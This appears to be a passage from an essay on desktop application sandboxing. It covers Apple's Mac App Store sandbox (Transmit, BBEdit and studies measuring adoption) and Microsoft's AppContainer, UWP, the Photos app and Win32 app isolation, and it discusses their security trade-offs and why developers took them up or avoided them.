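On 4 June 2018 Apple (2018) announced a redesigned Mac App Store and named some of the apps that would soon join it, including Microsoft Office, Adobe's Lightroom CC, BBEdit, and Panic's file transfer program Transmit. Panic had kept Transmit 5 out of the store until then. Sasser later explained, in remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *Transmit 5, the Mac App Store, and Privileged File Operations*, that Panic had doubted that Transmit would work well enough in the sandbox and that Apple cared much about the store. MacStories reported that on the day of Apple's announcement, Panic promised that improvements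 to the sandbox would let it offer every feature of Transmit 5 in the store version.

The improvements turned out to be modest. When Transmit arrived in the store that November, Daniel Jalkut, who had urged Apple in 2012 to widen its list of permissions, examined the ones Transmit held. In Bitsplitting's *Mac Sandboxing* (2018), he reported finding one he had never seen before. Developers had to apply to Apple for this permission, which lets a program ask the user to let it work on files that belong to another account, including root. Working on such files was one of the features that Panic would have had to cut from Coda four years earlier.

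Tsai (2018), in *Transmit 5 on the Mac App Store*, called the change "a very narrow enhancement to support Transmit (and perhaps BBEdit)". Six years after the sandbox became compulsory, another developer, Max Seelemann, counted six kinds of temporary exception in Transmit. The store version also lacked a button for opening a folder in Terminal, the same feature SourceTree's developer had worried about in 2012. Panic says it removed the button at Apple's request.

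Changes to how the store sold software also mattered. Bare Bones Software's *Mac App Store FAQs for BBEdit Customers* credits both the operating system and the store's business terms for BBEdit's return. The store still had no paid upgrades, but subscriptions gave developers another way to earn money from existing customers. Transmit cost about $25 a year in the store or $45 once from Panic. According to MacRumors' *BBEdit Returns to Mac App Store*, BBEdit cost $39.99 a year in the store or $49.99 once from Bare Bones.

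Office joined the store in January 2019, also with subscriptions, as Apple's *The Mac App Store welcomes Office 365* (2019) announced. The sandbox probably had not kept it out, because Tsai's *Posts Tagged “Sandboxing”* includes a post about Office 2016 and sandboxing from January 2016, three years earlier.

### BBEdit's permission for the whole disk

Bare Bones sandboxed BBEdit in version 12.6, released in February 2019. In Bare Bones Software's *BBEdit 12.6 Release Notes*, the company listed features that needed more than the files and folders its user opened:

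- finding BBEdit's own support folder when the user keeps it in Dropbox or iCloud Drive
- checking whether a file belongs to a Git or Subversion project
- reading `.editorconfig` files, which hold a project's formatting rules, and ctags files, which help BBEdit complete names and find definitions
- previewing unsaved changes to a web page, for which BBEdit writes a temporary copy beside the original so that links still work
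- saving backups and recovery files beside the original
- opening a file by name, which can mean searching folders the user has never opened in BBEdit
- letting the user type a file's location instead of picking it

Giving BBEdit access to a project's folder would usually cover the project's backups, previews and Git information. But access to one project folder isn't enough for searching by name or typing in a location, and people who edit files all over the disk would have to keep granting access to new folders.

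Bare Bones designed BBEdit 12.6 to ask, when first opened, for the same access to files that an unsandboxed version would have. According to Bare Bones Software's *BBEdit and App Sandboxing*, the user clicks "Allow" to confirm access to the top folder of the startup disk. BBEdit saves this access in a bookmark, so it only has to ask once. Tsai (2019), in *BBEdit 12.6 to Return to the Mac App Store*, noted that the bookmark also covers every other disk connected to the Mac.

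BBEdit makes this request through Apple's file dialog because developers have few other ways to ask. Squires (2021), in *To distribute in the Mac App Store or not*, complained that a program cannot ask the user directly for access to a folder, but has to use an open or save dialog or have the user drag the folder in. The user is answering a security question in this dialog, whereas in an ordinary powerbox they would be choosing a file to work on. Tsai doubted that most people would understand what clicking the button did, and added that they had no way to check later which programs still had access to which folders.

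### How much protection remains

Bare Bones told its users that granting this access "in no way compromises your security". This is true when compared with earlier versions of BBEdit, which already ran with the user's full permissions. Tsai had run BBEdit without a sandbox for almost 25 years and did not object to continuing.

But BBEdit is much less secure with access to the whole disk than with access only to the files its user opens. Apple built the sandbox to contain attacks such as a malicious text file that exploits a bug in an app. If such a file exploited a bug in BBEdit, the wider access would let the attacker read, change or delete the user's other documents. The attacker could probably also send copies to another computer, since Desktop Insights' *BBEdit*, a scan of version 16.1 from November 2026, lists permission for incoming and outgoing network connections.

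The sandbox still restricts BBEdit. The scan shows no permission for the camera, microphone or address book. BBEdit can send commands only to programs that Bare Bones has listed in a temporary exception, which makes it harder for an attacker to use BBEdit to control Terminal, for example. Tsai found this restriction "kind of a drag", because other developers could no longer add an "Edit in BBEdit" command to their programs without getting onto the list.

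An attacker with access to the user's files may be able to get around even these limits. Terminal runs commands from a settings file in the home folder whenever the user opens a new window. If the attacker can use BBEdit to add a command to that file, Terminal will later run it outside BBEdit's sandbox.

Tsai raised a similar worry about other programs. A sandboxed program with permission to send commands to BBEdit might be able to use BBEdit to fetch files it cannot reach on its own. He had not tested this, and noted that the older BBEdit could have been misused in the same way. But people might not expect such misuse from two sandboxed programs from the store.

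BBEdit still cannot freely change files that belong to other users, and it can access certain protected folders only if the user turns on Full Disk Access in the system settings. These limits also apply to unsandboxed programs, so they don't make the sandbox any more useful. For the user's ordinary documents, Tsai's description of the arrangement as "kind of security theater" is mostly fair.

### The version outside the store

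Bare Bones soon made the copies of BBEdit distributed outside the store less intrusive. According to the *BBEdit 12.6.2 Release Notes*, they no longer asked for access at launch, but they were still sandboxed and some oddities remained. For example, the system could quarantine files that a user opened from the command line, marking them as if they came from an untrusted source. Users who ran into this could still click "Allow" in BBEdit's settings.

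Bare Bones could probably stop asking users for access because it could declare broad access in advance. In a developer forum thread, *Access dot folder file from macOS app with App Sandbox*, an Apple support engineer known as Quinn wrote that, in his experience, the store's reviewers typically reject temporary exceptions, but developers who sell elsewhere are free to use them. The 2026 scan of BBEdit's direct version lists temporary exceptions for reading and writing files in the home folder and elsewhere on the disk. The scan doesn't show which folders they cover, but they would explain why BBEdit doesn't need to ask. The result may be close to the home-folder permissions that many Linux programs declare.

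Panic instead kept two versions of Transmit. The one in the store is sandboxed, but an October 2026 scan by Desktop Insights lists no sandbox permission for the one on Panic's site. In its own comparison of the two, Panic lists "no sandboxing limitations" as a benefit of buying directly.

### Who could bargain with Apple

Apple and these developers each had something the other wanted. Apple was relaunching a store that several respected programs had left, and it used BBEdit and Transmit to promote it. Panic and Bare Bones could reach more customers through the store, but they could do without it because they already sold their programs directly. Bare Bones says it discussed the store's problems with Apple many times after 2014 and later worked closely with Apple to make the two versions of BBEdit identical.

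Apple still got much of what it wanted. Both programs adopted the sandbox, and Transmit gave up its Terminal button. Apple also wouldn't let Panic mention on Transmit's purchase screen that people could buy the program without a subscription. Tsai reports that Panic instead included a link for emailing the company about subscription problems, and an automatic reply told customers about the direct version.

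Other developers couldn't tell whether Apple would treat them the same way as Bare Bones. For years, programs had been able to ask for access to the whole disk, but Tsai thought few had done so because everyone assumed Apple would reject them. One reader of his blog warned developers not to read BBEdit's prompt as a change in policy and said they would be sorry if they copied it.

Within a month of BBEdit's return, Apple's reviewers turned down a much smaller request. Matthias Gansrigler's program Yoink could install a PDF service if the user clicked a button and granted access to one particular folder. *Folder Access and Inconsistent App Review* (Tsai, 2019) describes how reviewers told him to remove the feature, which Apple had approved in an earlier version, citing a rule that programs must be "appropriately sandboxed". The reviewers may have objected to the installation more than the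 access, so this doesn't prove that Apple favoured Bare Bones. But it shows why a small developer would hesitate to spend weeks on a feature that depended on a reviewer's approval. When Tsai asked Apple whether it would allow certain features in his own programs, Apple told him to build them and submit them to find out.

Panic settled its differences with the store but never brought Coda back to it. In 2020 it announced that Coda would become a new program, Nova, which it sells outside the store. In late 2025, the developer of another programming tool asked on Apple's forum whether to keep trying for the store's approval or sell the program directly, "like Panic Nova" (*Why can’t sandboxed mac app store apps have full disk access*).

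## How many Mac programs are sandboxed, with and without a rule

Most of the developers who argued publicly about the sandbox had well-known programs, and thousands of others never wrote about it. Blochberger and colleagues measured what those others did. Between November 2017 and September 2018, they downloaded all the free programs they could find in the German Mac App Store. This gave them 8,366 programs, about a quarter of the store. For comparison, they took 4,672 programs from MacUpdate, a website that lists Mac software and doesn't require sandboxing.

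### The 2018 count

The researchers first read each program's entitlements to see whether its developer had switched the sandbox on. Then they started the program, waited about 30 seconds for it to finish loading, and used the operating system to check whether it was running in a sandbox. They counted a program as sandboxed only if it passed both checks, as 7,825 programs in the store (93.53%) and 511 on MacUpdate (10.94%) did.

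In the second check, six programs from the store and eleven from MacUpdate ran without a sandbox even though they had the entitlement. The entitlement lists of the six store programs began with an invisible marker that some text files carry. Because of a bug, macOS could not read lists that began this way, so it ran the programs without a sandbox. The researchers assumed that the marker was accidental, but any developer could have added it deliberately to get an unsandboxed program into the store. Apple fixed the bug in macOS 10.13.5.

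Another 535 store programs had no sandbox entitlement. Almost all of them dated from before June 2012, when the rule took effect, and Apple had let them stay. Their developers showed little interest in sandboxing them. In ten months of daily checks, the researchers found only nine store programs that had both a sandboxed and an unsandboxed version. Some of the rest were probably abandoned, but others had received updates since the rule took effect.

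The store sample covered only programs that were free at some point during those ten months. The study cited earlier research that found little difference between free and paid apps, but that research was about phones. On the Mac, several of the programs that had the most trouble with the sandbox, such as Coda and Transmit, cost money. The count also gives a program with ten users the same weight as one with ten million.

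### The same program in two places

The gap between 94% and 11% doesn't prove that the rule led developers to sandbox more programs. The rule may only have affected where programs were distributed, with simple programs going to the store and programs that couldn't work in a sandbox going elsewhere.

Blochberger and colleagues tested this on 173 programs that appeared in both the Mac App Store and MacUpdate. Of these, 94 had a sandbox only in the store version, 53 had one in both versions, 26 had one in neither, and none had one only in the MacUpdate version.

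The developers of 147 programs had built a version that worked in a sandbox, and 94 of these programs (64%) also had an unsandboxed version in circulation. Differences between programs can't explain these 94 cases, because both versions are of the same program. The work of adapting a program to the sandbox can't explain them either, because the developers had already done it.

The comparison doesn't show why developers left the sandbox out. The researchers suggested that the MacUpdate copies might be out of date or might have extra features that needed more access, and left the question for later work. Panic's two versions of Transmit fit the second explanation. But the numbers would look the same if a developer had added a sandbox for the store and never replaced an old copy elsewhere.

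The 53 programs with a sandbox in both places suggest that some of the resistance was to the initial work. Among developers who had a sandboxed version, 36% also used the sandbox on MacUpdate, compared with 11% of all MacUpdate programs. Maintaining one version is easier than maintaining two, and a developer who has already made a program work in the sandbox may see no reason to remove it.

These 173 programs are a little over 1% of the total. The researchers matched them by an identifier inside each program, so they missed any program that used different identifiers in the two places. The group also excludes programs from developers who had left the store completely, and who probably had the most trouble with the sandbox.

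### Whether voluntary use has risen

In their 2024 paper *R+R*, Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova of MacPaw, a software company in Kyiv, repeated the study with the same two checks. They added programs from GitHub, where developers publish code, and Homebrew, a tool for installing software from the command line. They called this third group open source, although Homebrew's list also includes closed-source programs such as Slack.

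| Where the programs came from | Study | Programs analysed | Sandboxed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 2019 | 8,366 | 7,825 | 93.53% |
| MacUpdate | 2019 | 4,672 | 511 | 10.94% |
| Mac App Store | 2024 | 4,314 | 4,275 | 99.10% |
| MacUpdate | 2024 | 564 | 147 | 26.06% |
| GitHub and Homebrew | 2024 | 1,757 | 313 | 17.81% |

The share of MacUpdate programs that were sandboxed more than doubled. Pastukhova and colleagues took this as a sign that more developers outside the Mac App Store were choosing to use the sandbox, probably because of industry trends and user expectations.

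I'd be wary of that reading, a careful reader might say, and the numbers behind the percentage give good grounds for it.

The researchers collected over 7,000 programs from MacUpdate, selected 2,239 for analysis, and got a result from both checks for only 564. Some downloads were damaged, some programs wouldn't start, and for others one of the two checks failed. If none of the 1,675 programs that dropped out had a sandbox, the true share of sandboxed programs would be under 7%, lower than in 2018. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which programs dropped out.

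Old programs were probably lost from the sample more often than new ones. Apple ended support for 32-bit programs in 2019, so many programs that ran on the first study's computers could not start on a newer Mac. Many of those programs predated the sandbox, so losing them raises the sandboxed share even if no developer has changed anything. The same effect may explain much of the rise in the store, where nearly all the unsandboxed programs were old.

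The 2024 study also compared versions of the same program, but it did not compare these results with the earlier ones because it covered so few programs. Of the 27 programs in both the store and MacUpdate, 14 had a sandbox only in the store version, 12 in both versions and one in neither. Of the 50 programs in both the store and the GitHub and Homebrew group, 23 had a sandbox only in the store version, 26 in both versions and one in neither. About half of the developers with a sandboxed version still offered one without a sandbox.

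Differences in sampling may explain most of the increase between two 2026 counts of sandboxed Mac programs. Desktop Insights' *State of Desktop App Development 2026* (2026) reported in March that 416 of 2,440 programs (17.0%) had the sandbox entitlement. In November, Desktop Insights' *Statistics* (2026) reported 6,980 of 13,327 (52.4%), but 5,805 of the programs in that sample came from the Mac App Store. If all of those were sandboxed, only 1,175 of the other 7,522 (about 16%) were.

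Desktop Insights collects its Mac programs from Homebrew, GitHub and the store, according to its *FAQ*. It reads the program files but doesn't do the second check, on the running program. Its 16% is close to the 17.81% that Pastukhova and colleagues found among GitHub and Homebrew programs two years earlier. Voluntary use may have grown a little since 2018, but there is no sign of growth since 2024.

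In the March count, 22.1% of programs written specifically for Apple's system had the sandbox entitlement, compared with only 1.9% of those built with Electron, which lets developers use web technology to make one program for several operating systems. Developers who choose Electron to avoid writing separate Mac code have little reason to do extra work that benefits only the Mac version.

Developers outside the store adopt other security measures when macOS requires them. Since macOS 10.15, Apple has by default required programs to pass an automated malware check, called notarization, before they can launch. Blochberger and colleagues expected this to change results outside the store drastically. In the November 2026 count, about 95% of the Mac programs from outside the store were notarized or had a developer signature that Apple recognises. But notarization doesn't require a sandbox, and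 it is usually much easier for developers because the program can keep full user authority.

### What sandboxed programs ask for

Of all the sandboxed programs in the 2019 study, 65.88% had permission to make outgoing network connections and 45.42% could read and write files the user picked in a dialog. Other permissions were much rarer. About 14% could print, and about 5% could use the microphone.

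These averages don't show how the store differs from MacUpdate. In the store, only 43% of sandboxed programs could read and write files the user picked, and another 8% could only read them, so roughly half didn't open the user's documents through the file dialog at all. On MacUpdate, 81% of sandboxed programs could read and write such files. The sandbox takes away little that the developer of a game or a weather program needs, and programs like these help raise the store's figure to 94%.

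Few programs used temporary exceptions. The most common one, for controlling other programs, appeared in 3.2% of programs in the first study and 3.8% in the second. Apple's ordinary permissions may have been enough for nearly everyone. Reviewers may also have turned down requests for exceptions, or developers who needed them may have gone elsewhere.

Blochberger and colleagues concluded that developers choose permissions sensibly once they have to use a sandbox. Requests generally matched the program's purpose. Nearly 60% of weather programs asked for the user's location, for example, and games asked for the least. The researchers examined by hand the programs with the most permissions or the oddest combinations and found nothing suspicious. They did not check whether programs used their permissions, so they could have missed developers who asked for too much.

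Permissions also tended to accumulate. When developers updated a store program, they added entitlements more than twice as often as they removed them, a pattern other researchers had already found on Android. Unlike a missing permission, which breaks a feature and prompts complaints, an unnecessary one causes no visible problem.

Apple's reviewers may be partly responsible for the sensible choices. Developers can split a program into a main part and helpers, each with its own permissions, to limit what a flaw in one part exposes. In Apple's store, 94 of 135 helpers had less access than the main program, as Apple intended. On MacUpdate, 199 of 283 had more, and nearly all of those had no sandbox. A sandboxed program can use an unsandboxed helper to do things it cannot do itself, which gives an attacker a possible way out of the sandbox. Some of the 511 sandboxed programs on MacUpdate were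 therefore less protected than the count suggests.

The permission figures also underrepresent demanding programs, because many of them weren't in the store. By 2018 it had lost SourceTree, Coda and many utilities whose developers would have needed the widest permissions. *Apple's App Stores Have Failed Creative Apps*, an essay from around 2019, used market surveys to identify the leading programs for audio, motion graphics, photos, text, interface design and video. None of the six was sandboxed or in the Mac App Store. The surveys were mostly website polls, some several years old, and a program's absence from the store doesn't prove that the sandbox kept it out.

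### What buyers could see

A developer might accept the drawbacks of a sandbox if it brought in customers, but customers could hardly tell which programs had one. The Eclectic Light Company reported in 2026 that the Finder, the Mac's file manager, shows neither whether a program is sandboxed nor what its entitlements are. Users need a separate tool, such as *Sandkorn*, to find out. According to its Mac App Store page, "it is hard to know what those restrictions are for each app".

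*MALET & Katalina*, a study of Mac malware (Attigah and Igbe, 2026), compares Apple's entitlements to Android permissions but describes the entitlements as less visible to users. Research on Android had suggested that the permissions an app requests can affect its popularity. Blochberger and colleagues looked for the same effect in the Mac App Store and found none, since programs with few stars had much the same entitlements as programs with many.

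Developers who asked for fewer permissions did not get better reviews, as one would expect when buyers can't see the permissions. But ratings are an imperfect measure, since they don't show how many people decided against a program, and the researchers compared sandboxed programs only with one another.

Blochberger and colleagues proposed that macOS warn users about unsandboxed programs, which might give developers outside the store a reason to adopt the sandbox. They acknowledged that researchers disagree about how well such warnings work. About nine in ten programs from outside the store would trigger the warning, so many users would probably learn to ignore it.

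### Why the iPhone was different

Apple didn't need iPhone customers to notice the sandbox. *Sandboxing on macOS* explains that Apple's systems other than macOS require sandboxing for all third-party apps. For years, the App Store was also the only official way for the public to get iPhone apps. People in the European Union can now get them from other sources, but iOS still sandboxes those apps, so developers can't avoid the sandbox by leaving the App Store.

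This removed the competition from unsandboxed apps that had troubled SourceTree's developer. iPhone users also had no older, unsandboxed versions of their apps to go back to.

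## Windows 8, UWP and the AppContainer sandbox

With Windows 8, in 2012, Microsoft tried to bring the iPhone's arrangement to the PC by introducing a new kind of program that always ran in a sandbox called AppContainer. But the same computers still ran programs written for Win32, the traditional Windows programming interface, with the user's full authority. Developers could keep writing Win32 programs, and mostly did.

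### How AppContainer checks a request

Windows gives every running program an access token that records which account it runs under. Each file has a list of the accounts that may use it, as does each key in the registry, the database where Windows and programs store settings. When a program tries to open a file or key, the kernel compares the token with the list. Traditionally, it checked only the user and the user's groups.

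AppContainer makes the program's own identity part of the comparison. According to Microsoft's *Implementing an AppContainer*, Microsoft added information to the token and changed the kernel's check so that existing access lists refuse sandboxed programs by default. It works like this:

1. The developer puts the program in a package with a manifest, a file that names the package and lists the capabilities, or permissions, that the program needs.
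2. Windows works out a security identity from the package's name. As Microsoft explains on its developer blog, the identity contains part of a cryptographic fingerprint of the name, so the same package always gets the same identity.
3. When the program starts, Windows puts this identity and the capabilities into the token, beside the user's identity.
4. When the program tries to open a file or registry key, the user must have the right to open it, as before. The access list must also have an entry for this package, for one of its capabilities, or for all sandboxed packages.

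Suppose Ana runs a sandboxed recipe program that tries to open `tax.pdf` in her Documents folder. The file's access list gives Ana full control, so an ordinary program running under her account could open it. The recipe program also passes the check on Ana's rights, but Windows requires a further entry for the program's package, for a capability it holds, or for sandboxed packages in general. The list has no such entry, so Windows returns an "access denied" error. Ana can still open the file in the recipe program by picking it in the system's file picker, which works as a powerbox.

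Network connections have no access lists, so Windows checks the program's token for a capability instead. Microsoft's *AppContainer isolation* lists separate capabilities for connecting to the internet, connecting to a local network and acting as a server. These controls are slightly finer than Apple's original switch for all outgoing connections. AppContainer also blocks the camera, microphone and location by default, and stops a program from interfering with other programs or their windows.

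The security blog MalwareTech tested these limits in *Advanced Desktop Application Sandboxing via AppContainer* with a small program that created an AppContainer and started a second copy of itself inside. The first copy put a text file on the desktop and added the container's identity to that file's access list. The second copy could open the file and its own installation folder, and could connect to the local network. Windows refused everything else it tried. The kernel made these checks, so the program could not avoid them by bypassing Microsoft's programming libraries.

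MalwareTech's test program was an ordinary desktop program. Windows 8 could already put such a program in an AppContainer, without a new interface or a store.

### The fresh start of 2012

Microsoft presented the sandbox to developers as one part of a much bigger change. In May 2012 it published *Delivering reliable and trustworthy Metro style apps*, a post by its employee John Hazen, with an introduction arguing that trustworthy programs needed "a fresh start" that Microsoft could not retrofit to an existing system. The new programs, called Metro apps, had a full-screen design for touch, and developers had to write them with new programming interfaces called the Windows Runtime, or WinRT. According to Corelan's *HITB2012AMS Day 1* (2012), notes from a security conference, people could get Metro apps only from the Windows Store.

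Hazen warned developers that programming interfaces outside the official set might stop working in a later version of Windows. InfoQ's *Metro Guidelines* (2012) reported that he also acknowledged developers could hide calls to forbidden interfaces, but said that this broke the store's policy.

In 2012, a Mac developer could turn on the sandbox for an existing program and see what broke, while a Windows developer first had to write a different program. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded in its planning notes, *Windows 8 Integration*, that nobody could simply port an existing program to Metro and that much ordinary desktop functionality would be missing. Developers who ignored Metro may therefore have done so for reasons unrelated to the sandbox.

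### UWP and the Desktop Bridge

In 2015, Windows 10 replaced Metro with the Universal Windows Platform (UWP). Microsoft's *A deeper dive into the Universal Windows Platform* (2015) described UWP as an evolution of the platform PCs had used since Windows 8. The same UWP program could run on PCs, phones, the Xbox console and the HoloLens headset, and it still ran in AppContainer. Microsoft also announced "bridges" to help developers reuse existing code.

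Microsoft offered developers features as a reward for moving to WinRT or UWP, much as Apple used iCloud. Some new parts of Windows, such as push notifications and live tiles (Start menu icons that showed updates), were at first available only to programs built with them. A developer writing on domenic.me in 2026 recalled that this led to some awkward designs. Programs like Chrome and Microsoft Office kept their old code and added a small WinRT or UWP program to reach the new features.

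The Desktop Bridge, which Microsoft developed under the name Project Centennial, made this unnecessary for many programs. A developer could package an existing Win32 program for the store and get automatic updates, notifications and live tiles. The program could stay outside AppContainer by declaring a capability called `runFullTrust`, which let it run with its user's full permissions.

The store showed customers a label on full-trust programs. Microsoft's *App permissions* gives the label as "Access all your files, peripheral devices, apps, programs, and registry", and warns that the privacy settings cannot control most of what such a program does. But every full-trust program got this label, whether it was a calculator or a backup tool, so it didn't help customers choose between them.

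Apple kept sandboxing as a requirement for its store and lost programs like SourceTree and Coda. Microsoft instead dropped the requirement to attract programs, so a program's presence in its store no longer meant it was sandboxed. Windows S mode, a setting that allows only programs from the store, therefore adds little evidence about sandboxing, because those programs can include full-trust ones.

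By 2018 some observers considered UWP a failure. Thurrott's *UWP Failed … and Now Apple and Google are Copying It* said that the platform "has failed by any measure". This is a commentator's opinion, and there are no counts of sandboxed Windows programs comparable to those Blochberger and colleagues made for the Mac, so the best evidence of low uptake is Microsoft's own change of course.

OnMSFT's *Build 2019* (2019) reported that Microsoft was opening UWP's features to Win32 programs because developers had been slow to take up universal apps. Kevin Gallo, who ran Microsoft's work on tools for Windows developers, told the journalist Mary Jo Foley in 2019 that "we shouldn't have gone that way" with the earlier policy. Thurrott's *Microsoft Confirms UWP is Not the Future of Windows Apps* reported that he thought it had created a "massive divide" between Win32 and UWP developers. He also called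 it a mistake to have restricted features such as touch and digital ink to UWP, according to the Polish site CentrumXP's *Po prostu Aplikacje Windows Microsoft polaczy Win32 i UWP*.

Microsoft's *Developing for all 1 billion Windows 10 devices and beyond* (2020) announced Project Reunion, which became the Windows App SDK. The SDK gives ordinary Win32 programs most of what had been exclusive to UWP, including its modern interface controls, so developers no longer have to accept the AppContainer sandbox to get those features.

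### Other reasons developers stayed away

Most of the explanations people gave for UWP's failure would have applied without a sandbox.

One reason developers avoided UWP was that many of their customers couldn't run the programs. Nine months after Windows 10's launch, Windows 7 still had a huge number of users and did not support WinRT, according to an analysis on the IT site Petri. Win32 programs ran on both Windows 7 and Windows 10, so a developer who chose UWP did more work to reach fewer people.

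The extra customers were supposed to come from phones and other devices. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Universal Windows Platform is not dead* argued that people would have seen UWP as ahead of its time if Windows tablets and phones had succeeded. Those devices didn't succeed, and even if they had, the benefit may have been smaller than Microsoft thought. Thurrott's *Microsoft Explains the Future of the Windows 10 App Platform* said that most developers write for one kind of device, and that the "millions and millions" of existing codebases were impossible to move to UWP. Microsoft had promised in 2015 that developers could reuse a lot of their code, but that still left a great deal to rewrite.

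Microsoft's own UWP apps were not very convincing either. According to the Petri analysis, the Mail and Calendar programs in Windows 10 made a poor first impression. The UWP versions of Word and Excel were better, but Microsoft's subscribers had little reason to use them instead of the full desktop versions. Windows Latest's *Microsoft didn’t expect Win32 to survive until 2026* (2026) reported that developers had lost trust in Microsoft after it introduced and abandoned one framework after another, and that many turned to web technology instead.

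UWP's missing features are harder to separate from the sandbox, because a sandbox removes features by design, but UWP was also new and incomplete. In 2026, the developer at domenic.me found similar gaps in the Windows App SDK, which doesn't require a sandbox, while writing a small program to black out spare monitors. The SDK even lacked a way to fit a window to its contents automatically, which an earlier Microsoft framework had. AppContainer can't have caused those gaps, so it probably didn't cause all of UWP's either.

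Writers disagree about how much harm the sandbox itself did. Windows Latest called UWP "too restrictive, heavily sandboxed" and said it alienated developers who needed deep access to the system. The Petri analysis agreed that AppContainer was unsuitable for programs that hook deeply into Windows or need administrator rights, but did not describe this as the biggest problem, because most consumer programs could work within the sandbox. Evidence from the Mac supports Petri's view, because simple programs there mostly adapted without much trouble.

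On the Mac, researchers could compare the sandboxed and unsandboxed versions of a program. A similar comparison on Windows would not isolate the sandbox's effect, because a Win32 program and its UWP replacement usually also differed in their interface, their code and the devices they ran on.

The Windows App SDK allows a slightly better test, because it separates the sandbox from the rest of UWP. *Security with Windows Applications and AppContainers* explains how a developer can put a packaged program in AppContainer whether it uses the new SDK or one of Microsoft's older frameworks. If developers had objected only to rewriting their programs, some should now be switching the sandbox on, but there is little sign that many have. They also have little to gain from it, though, so they may be more indifferent to the sandbox than opposed to it.

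### Microsoft Photos before and after

Microsoft moved its own Photos program, which comes with Windows, from UWP to the Windows App SDK, which also took it out of AppContainer. It published its developers' account of the move in June 2024 (Microsoft, 2024).

In the sandbox, Photos had to ask the user to choose the folder before it could save an edited picture, such as `foo_edited.jpg`, next to the original `foo.jpg`. It did not need to ask when running outside the sandbox. SourceTree's developer had objected to the same kind of extra dialog.

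Speed was a bigger problem. The UWP function for listing the files in a folder could be "orders of magnitude slower" than the Win32 one. The developers blamed this partly on permission checks and partly on the function having to work across different devices. Listing a collection of more than 100,000 files took minutes instead of seconds.

While Photos was still a UWP program, it got round this with a second program, `PhotosService.exe`, which ran outside AppContainer and read the user's files for it. This helper depended on the `runFullTrust` capability, and the two programs needed a private channel to communicate. So the sandboxed Photos already had an unsandboxed part, as many Mac programs did. An attacker who took over the sandboxed part would still have had to get the helper to do something harmful. That gave some protection, but less than people would expect from a program that Windows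 described as sandboxed.

The new Photos does all this in one process with the user's permissions. The developers said the design was much simpler and faster. The design is probably less safe, because an attacker who exploits a bug in Photos may now be able to reach the user's other files directly.

Photos is good evidence that AppContainer had real drawbacks, and that even Microsoft's own developers would rather avoid them. It doesn't show that the sandbox was their main reason for leaving UWP, because the move also gave them a newer web browser component and let them fix bugs in the platform without waiting for a Windows update. They included these among the benefits that they wrote "significantly outweigh the development cost". The slow file listing was also partly a flaw in UWP's design, and a faster sandboxed version might have been possible.

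### Sandboxing only the risky part of a program

Some of the most widely used Windows programs had already adopted sandboxes with little complaint from users. These sandboxes confined only the part of the program most likely to be attacked.

Google's Chrome browser has worked this way since its launch in 2008. The code that interprets web pages is enormous and handles whatever any website sends it, so Chrome runs it in separate processes with very little access to the computer. A main process outside the sandbox opens files and manages the windows. When a user uploads a photo, the main process shows the file dialog and passes the chosen photo to the page, so the page's code never needs access to the Pictures folder. Microsoft's Edge now uses the same underlying browser and divides its work the same way.

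Adobe did something similar with Reader X, the 2010 version of its PDF viewer. Its Protected Mode, on by default, put the code that reads and displays a PDF into a restricted process. When that code needed to do something outside its limits, it asked a more privileged process, which checked the request against a set of rules. The first version was far from complete, since it mainly restricted what an attacker could change and left more freedom to read files, but users saw the same program as before.

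These early sandboxes predated AppContainer and relied on a Windows feature called low integrity, which stops a process from altering most of the user's files. According to MalwareTech, a low-integrity process could still open network connections freely and interfere with other low-integrity processes. Malware confined in one could therefore tamper with a browser's restricted processes and steal data from them. AppContainer blocks both the unrestricted network access and the interference between processes.

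Confining a component avoids most of the problems that sandboxed Mac programs ran into. The code that draws a web page doesn't need to search the home folder or control Terminal, so users lose no features they want when it is confined. Features that need wide access stay in the main process. The developer also chooses what to confine and can change that if something breaks, without asking a store's reviewers for an exception.

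Splitting a program into sandboxed and unsandboxed parts is still a lot of work, and Photos shows how much complexity it adds. Google and Adobe had a strong reason to do it because attackers constantly targeted browsers and PDF readers. The developer of a small utility has no such pressure. This kind of sandbox also gives no protection if the developer is hostile or if an attacker finds a bug in the unsandboxed part.

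### Retrofitting the sandbox to Win32

In June 2023 Microsoft released a preview of Win32 app isolation, which puts existing desktop programs into AppContainer, something its 2012 post had said would not work. The goals listed in Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) were to limit the damage from a hijacked program, reduce the work for developers, and avoid leaving security decisions to users "via cryptic security prompts".

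Microsoft built a tool for developers, the Application Capability Profiler. The developer runs the program in a "learn mode", in which Windows allows actions the sandbox would have refused and records which capability was missing for each. The developer then copies the list into the manifest. This is much quicker than waiting for features to fail one by one, but the tool can only record what the program does during the test. It also can't determine whether the program needed a particular file, so a developer who accepts the whole list may give the program more access than necessary.

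Microsoft recognized that most people can understand a prompt about their documents or camera, but not one about a registry key. It considered such obscure prompts dangerous as well as annoying, because a hijacked program could ask for an obscure file or key, get a confused user to agree, and use that access to escape the sandbox.

App isolation is therefore designed to avoid permission prompts. As on the Mac, choosing a file, including from the right-click menu, counts as permission for the program to use it. A Windows component called the Brokering File System then opens the file for the program. If a program expects to write to certain shared files or registry keys, Windows can give it private copies, so it keeps working without changing the originals. A program can ask the user for access to other files only if its developer has declared a capability for prompting. Access to the camera,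 microphone and location always requires the user's consent.

Microsoft's *App isolation release notes* show that removing the prompts took time. Later versions removed some that appeared when a program browsed folders in an older way or merely looked up a folder's display name. They also let isolated programs print and show icons in the system tray, near the clock.

The sandbox is still optional. Sanfilippo noted in an analyst's report, *Win32 App Isolation* (2023), that developers have to package their programs to use it, so it protects against accidental weaknesses but not against rogue programs. Microsoft could hardly make it compulsory without breaking software that people depend on. Since October 2024, developers have been able to ship one package that runs isolated on recent versions of Windows and with full trust on older ones. This makes the sandbox easier to adopt, but people using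 the same program can have very different protection depending on their version of Windows.

Microsoft describes app isolation as the intended default for Windows, but its *App isolation overview* still labelled the feature a preview in January 2026, two and a half years after its release. App isolation requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, and the newest features in its release notes date from November 2024. Neither page names a program that uses it. The overview says developers need to change little or none of their code, but a 2026 packaging tool on PowerShell Gallery, a site for sharing Windows scripts, warns that many older programs break because they expect broad access to files and the registry.

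Thurrott's *Win32 App Isolation Enters Public Preview* raises the possibility that Win32 app isolation came from Windows 10X, a simplified version of Windows that was meant to run Win32 programs in containers. Microsoft cancelled 10X in 2021 before releasing it, so developers and users never had the chance to accept or reject that approach.

### Consent for ordinary programs in 2026

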